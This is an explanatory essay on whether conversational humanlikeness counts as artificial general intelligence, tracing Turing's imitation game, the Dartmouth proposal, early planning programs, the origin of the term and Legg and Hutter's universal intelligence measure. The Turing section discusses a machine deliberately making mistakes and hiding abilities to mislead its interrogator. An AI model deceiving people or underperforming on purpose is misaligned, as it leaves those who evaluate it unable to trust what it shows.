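# Would a Machine That Passes for Human in Conversation Count as Artificial General Intelligence?

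## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an artificial system with broad abilities at about the human level. Several large companies have made it their stated goal, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A small community of researchers took up the idea well before they did. People who use the term have never agreed on what such a system would have to do. Some would accept a machine that nobody can tell from a person in conversation. Others would also require it to plan and act over months or years, or to solve problems that now occupy whole institutions.

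Language models have made the disagreement pressing. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments in which questioners chatted with both a person and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to play a human character. They judged the model to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. This result has not produced agreement that AGI exists. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that he believed the company had reached AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes researchers who doubt that it has.

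### The basic terms

"Broad abilities at about the human level" is a loose definition that combines two separate measures, breadth and level of ability. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. A system far beyond the best humans in nearly every field would be a superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, complains that many people who now speak of AGI really mean superintelligence, or mean consciousness, which is a separate matter.

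The human standard is also vague. OpenAI has sometimes described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools and memory. The threshold would be very different for a typical adult, a competent professional and the best expert in each field.

A large language model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a vast number of internal numerical settings. Its basic training consists of predicting text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When people use it through a chat window, it is called a chatbot. People have recently mistaken chatbots of this kind for humans in the Turing test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and must say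 which is the person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 and called it the imitation game.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, sees the results and acts again. If someone wants a tennis court for Saturday, a chatbot can explain how to book one, while an agent opens the booking page, finds ten o'clock taken, tries eleven and confirms. The same language model can do both jobs, given access to the right software. Fried describes a video in which GPT-6 Astra booked a tennis court while also formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game.

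Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human direction. It is easy to overstate because a system can decide the steps towards a goal without choosing the goal. In mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, agents working with the company's research staff put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the research priorities and judged the results. An agent there may have considerable freedom in how it fixes a broken computing cluster but no say in whether the cluster is worth having.

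Benchmarks and time horizons are two kinds of measurement that come up often. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, puts an agent into unfamiliar interactive environments with no written instructions, so it has to work out the goal before it can pursue it. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. At that rate, a system with a time horizon of eight hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though it may finish each one in ten minutes.

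### Conversation, life planning and world-scale tasks

The demands people make of AGI fall roughly into three stages, which differ in how long the work lasts and how many people it would normally take.

In the everyday sense, a machine passes for human in conversation when the person talking to it does not suspect that it is a machine. For example, a woman selling a bicycle might exchange messages with an interested stranger for fifteen minutes, about the gears, the nearby hills and the stranger's bad knee, without suspecting that the stranger is a program. The Turing test is stricter because she would know that one of her two correspondents was a machine and would be trying to identify it.

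Life planning means choosing, carrying out and revising plans over months or years, across money, work, health and relationships. An ordinary success might begin with a man telling a system that he wants to retrain as a nurse without losing his flat. The system finds a course, works out what he can afford and applies for a grant. Eight months in, his father falls ill. The system moves him to part-time study, renegotiates the rent and postpones a placement in another city. Three years later he is qualified and solvent, and still sees his father at weekends. Each step is a small task, but it is hard to keep the steps consistent as circumstances change and to know when the original plan is no longer a good one.

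A world-scale task is a large open-ended problem, such as curing a disease or running an organisation, that normally takes many people and has no ready answer key. For example, a system would succeed if it took on a disease that has no treatment and, some years later, patients at an ordinary hospital were getting a drug that works. The work would include failed hypotheses, trials, manufacturing and dealing with regulators, and nobody could mark it along the way against a list of correct answers.

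These do not necessarily form a ladder in which each rung requires the one below. A system might contribute a great deal to curing a disease and still reveal itself as a machine within a minute of small talk, and a system that converses charmingly might be very bad at managing a budget.

### OpenAI's five levels

The clearest published scale of this kind is a five-level one from OpenAI, though the company did not publish it itself. According to the news site PYMNTS, OpenAI showed it to staff on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the levels from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced, and Goldman's *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024) adds detail on what the company meant by the second level. The last column below, which is not OpenAI's, matches each level to the nearest of the three stages.

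| Level | Name | What the system can do | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language | Conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand | None exactly |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions, for up to several days, on a user's behalf | Life planning, for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | Aid in invention | World-scale tasks |
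| 5 | Organisations | Do the work of an organisation | World-scale tasks |

The fit is rough. A system could reach level 3 by handling several days of errands and still be nowhere near managing the nurse's three-year plan. The meaning of level 4 depends heavily on one verb. In the document that Axios quotes, the AI "can aid in invention", which a good laboratory assistant also does. In the PYMNTS summary, it develops innovations, which sounds more like the inventor's role. OpenAI's leaders told staff in that meeting that their systems were at level 1 and close to level 2.

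OpenAI did not say where on this scale AGI begins. Axios introduced the scale as five levels of AGI, which would make even a chatbot an early form of it. Goldman pointed out that the term appeared nowhere in the list, and asked whether the company would claim AGI at level 5, at level 4 if an AI-aided invention cured cancer, or only at some future level 6. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's "Human Level"*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the upper levels describe superintelligence, so it is a mistake to present them as a scale of human-level AI. This objection has some merit, because no single person does the work of an organisation, and setting AGI at level 5 would therefore require more of a machine than of any human being.

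The names of the levels also need definitions. Axios suspected that the companies might simply be replacing one set of vague terms with another, since "human-level problem-solving" could prove as hard to define as AGI.

### Two senses of planning a life

Axios noticed another gap in OpenAI's scale, which has no level for systems that act on their own initiative. Even at level 5, someone could have told the system what the organisation was for. "An AI that can plan a life" could therefore mean one that plans towards a goal it was given or one that chooses its own goals, and people can switch between these meanings in an argument without noticing.

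One meaning is managing a user's affairs, where both the life and the goals belong to the user. A small example is filling in a draft tax return from a wage statement, which OpenAI says Astra can do. The nurse's retraining is a large one. The system may set dozens of intermediate goals that the user never hears about (find a cheaper insurer, get the form in by Friday), but each serves something the user wants. If he decides that nursing was a mistake, the plan no longer serves a purpose and the system should drop it.

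The other meaning is choosing and pursuing goals of one's own. A system that nobody has given a task might decide to study mosses, take paid translation work to cover its computing costs, and give up the mosses after two years because it has come to care more about something else. The life it is managing would be its own. Some of the usual headings, such as money and work, apply easily to such a life, but others apply only by analogy. It is far from clear, for example, what health would mean for a program that can run as many copies at once.

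A system might have one of these abilities without the other. It might manage other people's affairs very well but have no projects of its own, or have its own projects and pursue them badly. Someone who says that AGI must be able to plan over the long term could mean either ability, and the two require quite different evidence. A record of running households well would be enough to show that a system can manage a user's affairs, but it would be little evidence of whether the system could, or would, set its own direction.

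### History, concept and evidence

People who argue over whether AGI has arrived are often answering different questions. One is the historical question of what the field's founders, and those who later adopted the term AGI, set out to build. Much of the answer can be found in their papers. It matters to anyone who suspects that later writers have changed the goal. Musser finds grounds for that suspicion on both sides, since by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

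What general intelligence requires is a conceptual question, so we can't answer it by consulting archives. The founders may have chosen a poor target, and a machine might do exactly what one of them asked for and still fall short of general intelligence. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet to learn. That is a claim about what intelligence is, and it could be right even if none of the founding papers mentioned it.

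It is also unclear what passing a test proves. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from an organisation of researchers in the field, states that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Johnson told Information Age that a high benchmark score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system has crossed into another category of intelligence. Scores can also depend on the testing software. The AGI Society reports that the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize, the group that runs the benchmark, called the results meaningful progress and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The Turing test raises the same difficulty. Ben Bergen, a co-author of the UC San Diego study, thinks it increasingly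 measures humanlikeness, which may or may not be what Turing was after.

A dispute from November 2026 shows how easily questions about evidence get mixed with questions about what "AGI" means. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He argued that AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide the work for months. This argument combines a point about evidence, that a joint success does not show what the model could have done alone, with a view about the concept, that a general intelligence must be able to manage without a guide. One can accept the point about evidence and still reject the view, on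 the ground that a doctoral student who needs a supervisor is generally intelligent too.

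## What did Turing and the first AI researchers set out to build?

John McCarthy, the mathematician who chose the name "artificial intelligence", recalled how the field began in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). He credits Turing with the first proposal to pursue AI on stored-program computers, which hold their instructions in memory as nearly all computers now do. Turing made that proposal in the paper that describes his test.

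Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and set it aside within a paragraph. He wrote that answering it from the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" would mean taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He proposed a question about a game instead, and considered this new question closely related to the first and much less ambiguous.

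### The imitation game

In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, he may claim that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, but saying that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can type the same thing.

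Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part, and he puts this question in place of "Can machines think?". Later in the paper he gives the other part to a man, so that a machine and a person compete to seem human. People now call this version the Turing test. The philosopher Jack Copeland argues in his introduction to the paper that the man-and-woman game still sets the standard for scoring. The machine does well if interrogators misjudge it as often as they misjudge the man.

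Turing gives a short example of the questioning. The interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, and the machine declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks it to add 34,957 and 70,764, and after about thirty seconds it answers 105,621. Finally, the interrogator describes a chess position in which the machine has a king and a rook against a lone king, and the machine takes fifteen seconds to find the move that gives checkmate.

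The sum is wrong: the correct answer is 105,721, and a person would get the machine's figure by forgetting to carry the one into the hundreds column. Turing does not comment on the error, so it could be his own slip or the printer's, but a later passage makes it more likely that he intended it. Some critics had claimed that arithmetic would reveal the machine at once because its answers would be too accurate. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

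In Turing's imitation game, a machine can earn credit for doing worse than it could. To play well, it has to match a person, including a person's slowness and carelessness, and hide any ability that people lack. When the player in Turing's sample dialogue refuses to write a sonnet, the interrogator can't tell whether it could have written one. A good performance is therefore evidence that the machine resembles a person in conversation, but only indirect evidence of what it can do.

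The indirect evidence can still be strong. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing imagines an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's jovial Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing likened this to the oral examinations that teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Each reply depends on the one before, so a machine relying on prepared remarks would soon have trouble answering.

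### Talking about a task and doing it

Both sides of the present dispute can cite Turing's discussion of the game because of two sentences a few lines apart. In one, he writes that questions and answers seem "suitable for introducing almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In the other, he writes that the witnesses may brag as much as they like about their charms, strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

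The first sentence supports the view that conversation is enough. An interrogator can test planning by asking the witness for a household budget on a nurse's pay, then asking what to cut if the pay falls by a third. Questions can also cover medicine, law and engineering. The second sentence supports the view that AGI must act, because the interrogator cannot ask the witness to keep the household solvent for a year.

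Turing ruled out demonstrations for the limited purpose of separating intellectual capacities from physical ones, so as not to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He did not say whether carrying out a plan counts as an intellectual or a physical capacity. If the work consists of emails and payments, it hardly needs a body, but it does need more than talk. His chess example doesn't raise this problem, because naming a move in chess amounts to making it. Managing a household budget does, because the boiler may break in February and the plan will then have to change. Under Turing's rules, the interrogator can ask what a witness would do then but cannot see whether it copes.

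### A sufficient sign of thinking, and a forecast

Turing recognized that a machine might think, but so differently from us that it would fail his game, just as a man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game satisfactorily. This makes success a sufficient sign of thinking but not a necessary one. Copeland compares it to breathing unaided, which shows that someone is alive, though a person who can't do it may be alive too.

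So on Turing's view, a system that cured a disease but was hopeless at small talk might still be able to think. It also follows that he was not defining thinking. Thinking is not obviously the same as having broad abilities at about the human level, so even if a machine clearly passed his test, it would take a further argument to show that it had those abilities.

The best-known number in the paper comes from a prediction and is not part of the test. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes. The machine would therefore mislead such interrogators at least 30 per cent of the time. He introduced this as one of his own beliefs and went on to defend the use of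 conjecture in science. People who announce that a machine has passed because it fooled 30 per cent of its judges are treating his prediction about the year 2000 as a rule. It would be an odd pass mark, since his stated comparison was with the man-and-woman game and he never said how often the man would succeed.

Turing returned to the subject two years later in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who chaired. Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury and said the machine had to fool a considerable proportion of its members, though he still gave no percentage.

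Diane Proudfoot, another philosopher, draws on the script in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Turing told listeners that he did not want to define thinking and saw no need for anyone to agree on a definition. The jury could ask anything, and its questions did not have to be real questions any more than a barrister's do. The machine could use "all sorts of tricks". Newman asked when a machine would stand a chance with no questions barred, and Turing said that it would take at least a hundred years. His 1950 forecast of fifty years was for a different feat, which was to deceive an average questioner at a modest rate in five minutes of questioning.

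### The child machine

Turing said more about what he wanted to build in a less-quoted passage at the end of his 1950 paper. He described the remaining problem as finding out "how to programme these machines to play the game", so the game was a research goal for him as well as part of an argument. He estimated that about sixty programmers could write an adult mind directly if they worked steadily for fifty years and threw nothing away. He preferred to write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it.

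The machine's education would include punishment signals, which would make it less likely to repeat what it had just done, and reward signals, which would make it more likely to. But a teacher can convey very little this way, so the child machine would also need instruction in a language. Turing sketched how an instruction could lead to action. In his example, the machine holds as established facts that the teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. It can then infer the command itself. If its builders have made it carry out any command it classes as well established, it will start its homework.

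Turing hoped such machines would do much more than deceive someone for five minutes. He wrote that they might "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which is closer to the later idea of AGI than the rules of his game are. He was unsure where to begin. Some people favoured an abstract activity such as chess, while others wanted to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child. He thought researchers should try both. By writing "purely intellectual", he left out physical work, and he remarked that the child machine would have no legs and so could not be asked to fill the coal scuttle.

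### The Dartmouth proposal

The Americans who named the field had a different agenda. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to spend two months on the subject. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

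That list includes language but not deceiving a questioner, and the imitation game appears nowhere in the document. A note attached to a later mailing list is close in spirit to Turing's test. It describes the AI problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Like Turing's, this is a test of behaviour, but it covers every kind of behaviour and does not require anyone to mistake the machine for a person.

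Each proposer added a statement, and two of these describe planning without calling it that. Minsky wanted a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings. Given a problem, it would try out solutions inside the model before acting in the world. This preparation would make its actions look "rather clever". Rochester, borrowing from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, broke the process into steps. In his account, a person forms a goal, thinks of an action, and runs a kind of small engine in the brain to predict the result. If the prediction matches the goal, the person goes ahead.

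Rochester also considered what happens when every reasonable action fails, as with a typical scientific problem that nobody in the culture has solved. He suspected that the solver then needs a hunch, meaning randomness under some intelligent control, and he summed up his project as making a machine that would show originality. The field's first grant application thus included an interest in problems with no known solution, though nobody at Dartmouth proposed to have a machine cure a disease or run a company.

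The summer produced little. McCarthy recalled that the foundation paid half of what the group had asked for, the guests came for short stays that did not fully overlap, and there was no real joint work. Only two projects had results from working programs: Arthur Samuel's program that learned to play checkers, and the Logic Theory Machine, a theorem prover by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. McCarthy wrote that he and Minsky, by contrast, had theories.

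### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Simon and Shaw then wrote a program they called the General Problem Solver, which first ran in 1957. It worked by means-ends analysis. The program compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them and looked for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevented the operation, the program made removing the obstacle a new goal and applied the same method to it.

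Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between home and school is distance, and a car reduces distance. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop can fit one, but its staff don't know the parent needs it, so the parent has to phone them. Each goal, down to making the phone call, is set only to help achieve the one before it.

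The program was called "general" because its method was separate from the subject matter. The same program could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. But for each new subject, a person had to supply the objects, the permitted operations and a table showing which operations reduced which differences between the current state and the goal. By the standard of "broad abilities at about the human level", the program was general only in a very limited sense.

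The program also imitated people, though in a different sense from Turing's. Its developers recorded students thinking aloud as they worked on logic problems, then compared the transcripts with the program's sequence of steps. They wanted it to reach answers the way a person does, and it did not matter to them whether it could hold a conversation.

### From the desk to the airport

McCarthy approached planning through logic. By 1959 he had designed a program called the advice taker and presented it at a conference, though no one had yet written it. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) wrote that the ultimate objective was to make programs that "learn from their experience as effectively as humans do". A program would first have to be able to take in what people told it. He said a program had common sense if it automatically deduced a wide enough class of the immediate consequences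 of what it was told and already knew.

McCarthy's worked example is a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program begins with facts about places. In McCarthy's notation, `at(I, desk)` means that I am at the desk. The desk and the car are at home, home and the airport are in the county, home is walkable, and the county is drivable. The relation `at` is transitive, so whatever is at the desk is also at home. The program also has rules about what is possible. If a place x is walkable, two spots y and z are both in it, and I am at y, then I can walk from y to z, which McCarthy writes as `can(go(y,z,walking))`. The rule for driving is similar but requires the car to be at the starting place and me to be at the car. By another rule, after going somewhere I am there. The goal is one more premise, `want(at(I, airport))`. The program should draw eight conclusions from these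 premises, in roughly the following order.

| Step | Conclusion | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If I am at the desk, I can walk to the car | Desk and car are both at home, which is walkable |
| 2 | If I am at the car, I can drive from home to the airport | Both are in the county, which is drivable, and the car is at home |
| 3 | Once I have walked to the car, I am at the car | Going somewhere puts me there |
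| 4 | Once I have driven to the airport, I am at the airport | Going somewhere puts me there |
| 5 | From the desk, walking will get me to the car | Steps 1 and 3 |
| 6 | From the car, driving will get me to the airport | Steps 2 and 4 |
| 7 | From the desk, walking and then driving will get me to the airport | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Walk from the desk to the car | Step 7, together with where I am and what I want |

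Step 8 is an order, `do(go(desk, car, walking))`. McCarthy wrote that deducing it "initiates action". The machine in Turing's homework story works the same way, inferring a command that it is built to obey. But Turing's machine does what the teacher says, while the advice taker is given the man's goal and has to find the steps itself.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was in the audience and said the paper belonged in a Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. In *Discussion of the Paper*, he asked why the program should conclude that the man must walk to his car, when a taxi might be cheaper or the man might do better to cancel the flight. The premises left out the time, though the answer surely depends on when the plane leaves. His main complaint was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would have to pick out the few that mattered, and he did not think any program could do that for every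 problem.

McCarthy replied that he had never meant the trip as a practical problem. It was an example for thinking about kinds of reasoning, and he expected, too optimistically, that once researchers had solved the conceptual difficulties at this small scale they could easily add complexity. Some forty years later, *Getting to the Airport*, by Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues, described what had gone wrong. The best-known trouble was the frame problem. After the man has walked to the car, the program needs to infer that the car is still at home, but a rule about walking specifies only where the man is, not that everything else has stayed put. Lifschitz and colleagues had a program that could produce the two-step plan from a better set of axioms. They still had to choose the relevant facts by hand, and admitted that on this point the field had about as little to offer as in 1959.

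In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) said they wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring that a certain strategy will achieve "its assigned goal". The program was meant to find its own way to achieve a goal that someone else had chosen.

### One original goal or several

Conversation was Turing's original goal, though not every clause of his 1950 paper should be read as a specification. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes in the introduction to the paper, remembered it as "propaganda" more than philosophy, written quickly and with enjoyment to persuade people that computers could behave intelligently. The field as a whole did not share the goal. As early as 1956, Shannon and McCarthy objected to Turing's game as a definition of thinking, because a machine could in principle pass by looking up every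 reply in an enormous table.

Newell, Simon and McCarthy were working on planning in the 1950s, when no machine could hold a conversation, so it is wrong to claim that critics added planning once machines had learned to talk. However, the plans in their papers are tiny compared with what people now ask for. The trip to the airport takes two actions and perhaps an hour, and nothing unexpected happens on the way. McCarthy came closest to discussing longer projects when he remarked that an intelligent system needs some idea of partial success, because clear successes and failures on difficult problems are too rare to learn from. None of this is evidence that the founders required a machine to manage a life over several years, let alone choose its own goals.

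AI's founding aims included a machine that could converse competently and a machine that could work out how to reach a goal. Turing wrote about thinking machines, McCarthy about artificial intelligence, and Newell and Simon, for some years, about "complex information processing". None of them called their goal artificial general intelligence, which other people introduced as a term decades later.

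## What did the people who introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" mean by it?

The earliest known use of the phrase is in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, prepared it as a poster for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things molecule by molecule. Gubrud warned that this technology and "artificial general intelligence" could each set off an arms race that nobody could stop.

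### A replacement for human brains in industry and war

In the full text of *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud set three conditions for artificial general intelligence. A system had to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in almost any industrial or military operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". His examples were organising and running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The system did not have to resemble a brain, be conscious or have any ability that its work did not require.

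An artificial general intelligence in the original sense would not need to be able to pass for human. A system that runs a mine has to exchange messages with suppliers and engineers, but it can do so even if they know it is a machine.

Gubrud chose this definition because he worried that automation would remove human limits on war and preparation for it. During the Cold War, he argued, the supply of people limited the pace of weapons development. Engineers got tired and went home, and people resisted being herded into senseless wars. A fully automated war machine could go into action "without delay or resistance". It would need no human staff, but it would still plan on behalf of a user, the military command, and serve a government's purposes.

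He also doubted that such systems would stay at the human level for long, because they would work without breaks, have direct access to databases, and be copied without each copy needing twenty years of schooling. He thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability. The first definition of AGI therefore combined matching people with outdoing them, which later writers tried to separate.

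### A title for a book

The researchers who made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but found it better than the alternatives. One of these was "strong AI", which already had another meaning in philosophy and implied that everyone else's programs were weak. A few years later, someone pointed out Gubrud's earlier use to him.

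In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) admitted that general intelligence was not a fully well-defined term. Loosely speaking, they meant AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could handle "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and learn to handle new ones they knew nothing about when they were built.

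So autonomy comes near the start of the definition, before any problem-solving. "Self-control" could mean only that a system manages its own reasoning, as a person does when they stop guessing and decide to check. But the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a program that controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". That sounds more like a program with its own life than one that manages someone else's.

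They did not write that an AGI must choose its own goals, and saying that they required it would read too much into one sentence. But they did criticize SOAR, a large and long-running program that Allen Newell had started, as a disembodied tool for solving problems that lacked real autonomy or self-understanding. They also criticized the General Problem Solver of the 1950s because it did not learn.

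Autonomy was not always part of the idea. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a later volume describes AGI roughly as work on intelligence as a general-purpose capability that can extend to fundamentally new areas, and it does not mention self-control.

The 2007 book also gives some support to the view that conversation is enough. Pennachin and Goertzel regarded passing the Turing test as a sufficient but not necessary sign of AGI. Turing had taken the same view of his test, but had written only of thinking. They thought it unreasonable to expect a program without a body to talk convincingly about sex, ageing or having the flu. If passing is sufficient, a machine that passes must have the breadth and self-control in their definition, even though the interrogator sees only typed words. They did not explain why it must, and they noted that some theorists disagreed.

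They also claimed that AGI had been the original focus of AI research. This is fair with regard to breadth, but the Dartmouth proposal contains nothing about a program with its own worries and feelings.

### Universal intelligence

Legg wanted a more exact definition, so he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out to turn an ordinary description of intelligence into a formula. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

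In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. It gets a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, but if the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

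The agent learns its goal only from the rewards. Legg and Hutter considered explaining the goal to the agent in words, but decided that this assumed too much, since explanation doesn't work very well even with a dog or a cat. By their definition, therefore, an agent can have some intelligence without understanding any language.

They defined the universal intelligence of an agent as follows:

`Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)`

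| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of agent π (Υ is the Greek capital letter upsilon) |
| π | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action |
| μ | One environment: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the chances of each possible observation and reward |
| Σ | The sum over all environments in a set E, which contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
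| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits those four numbers but gives 58 as the next. 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, and Legg and Hutter wanted agents that prefer the simpler explanation to score higher on average.

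A specialized program scores poorly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would earn a very high reward at chess and almost none in other environments. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment. They remarked that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

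A machine that could only converse would be in Deep Blue's position. Suppose there were just three environments. The first is a trivial game that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time. The second rewards the agent for passing for human in a chat with a questioner. The third requires the agent to keep a household solvent for a year. The complexities in this table are invented and far too small, but the arithmetic is the same as in the real formula.

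| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Reward V | Weight × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating game | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversation | 4 | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |
| Household for a year | 6 | 1/64 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect conversationalist scores 1/16, or about 0.06. An agent that succeeded everywhere would score 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 = 21/64, or about 0.33, so the conversationalist gets about 19% of the possible total. An agent that mastered only the alternating game would score 1/4, four times the conversationalist's score, and one that could only run the household would score 1/64. The formula gives higher scores for success in more situations, especially simple ones, and no bonus for tasks that people find important or hard.

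Looking ahead also matters in the measure. In Legg and Hutter's example of a playground slide, an agent that rests at the bottom gets a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but on the next turn the agent slides down and earns more than five times what it would have earned by resting for both turns. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom.

Researchers often shrink future rewards by a fixed percentage per turn, which limits how far ahead an agent will plan. If a reward loses 5% of its value with each turn of delay, the limit is about 20 turns. Legg and Hutter rejected any such limit because, whatever it is, some task requires planning further ahead. They instead capped the total reward in each environment and let the environment determine when it arrives. A chatbot that failed every task with a distant payoff would lose marks for each one.

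Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be certain that a program is the shortest description of an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those never stop, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever do so. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, called the score only asymptotically computable, which means that a calculation can get ever closer to the true value without reaching it. The natural workaround is to test the agent in a random sample of environments and weight the results.

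A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter called the reference machine. Suppose the reference machine in the three-environment example had a built-in simulation of a questioner. The conversation might then take 2 bits to describe and the alternating game 4, so the same system would score 1/4 out of 21/64, or 76% of the total instead of 19%. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they acknowledged that they had no elegant solution to the problem.

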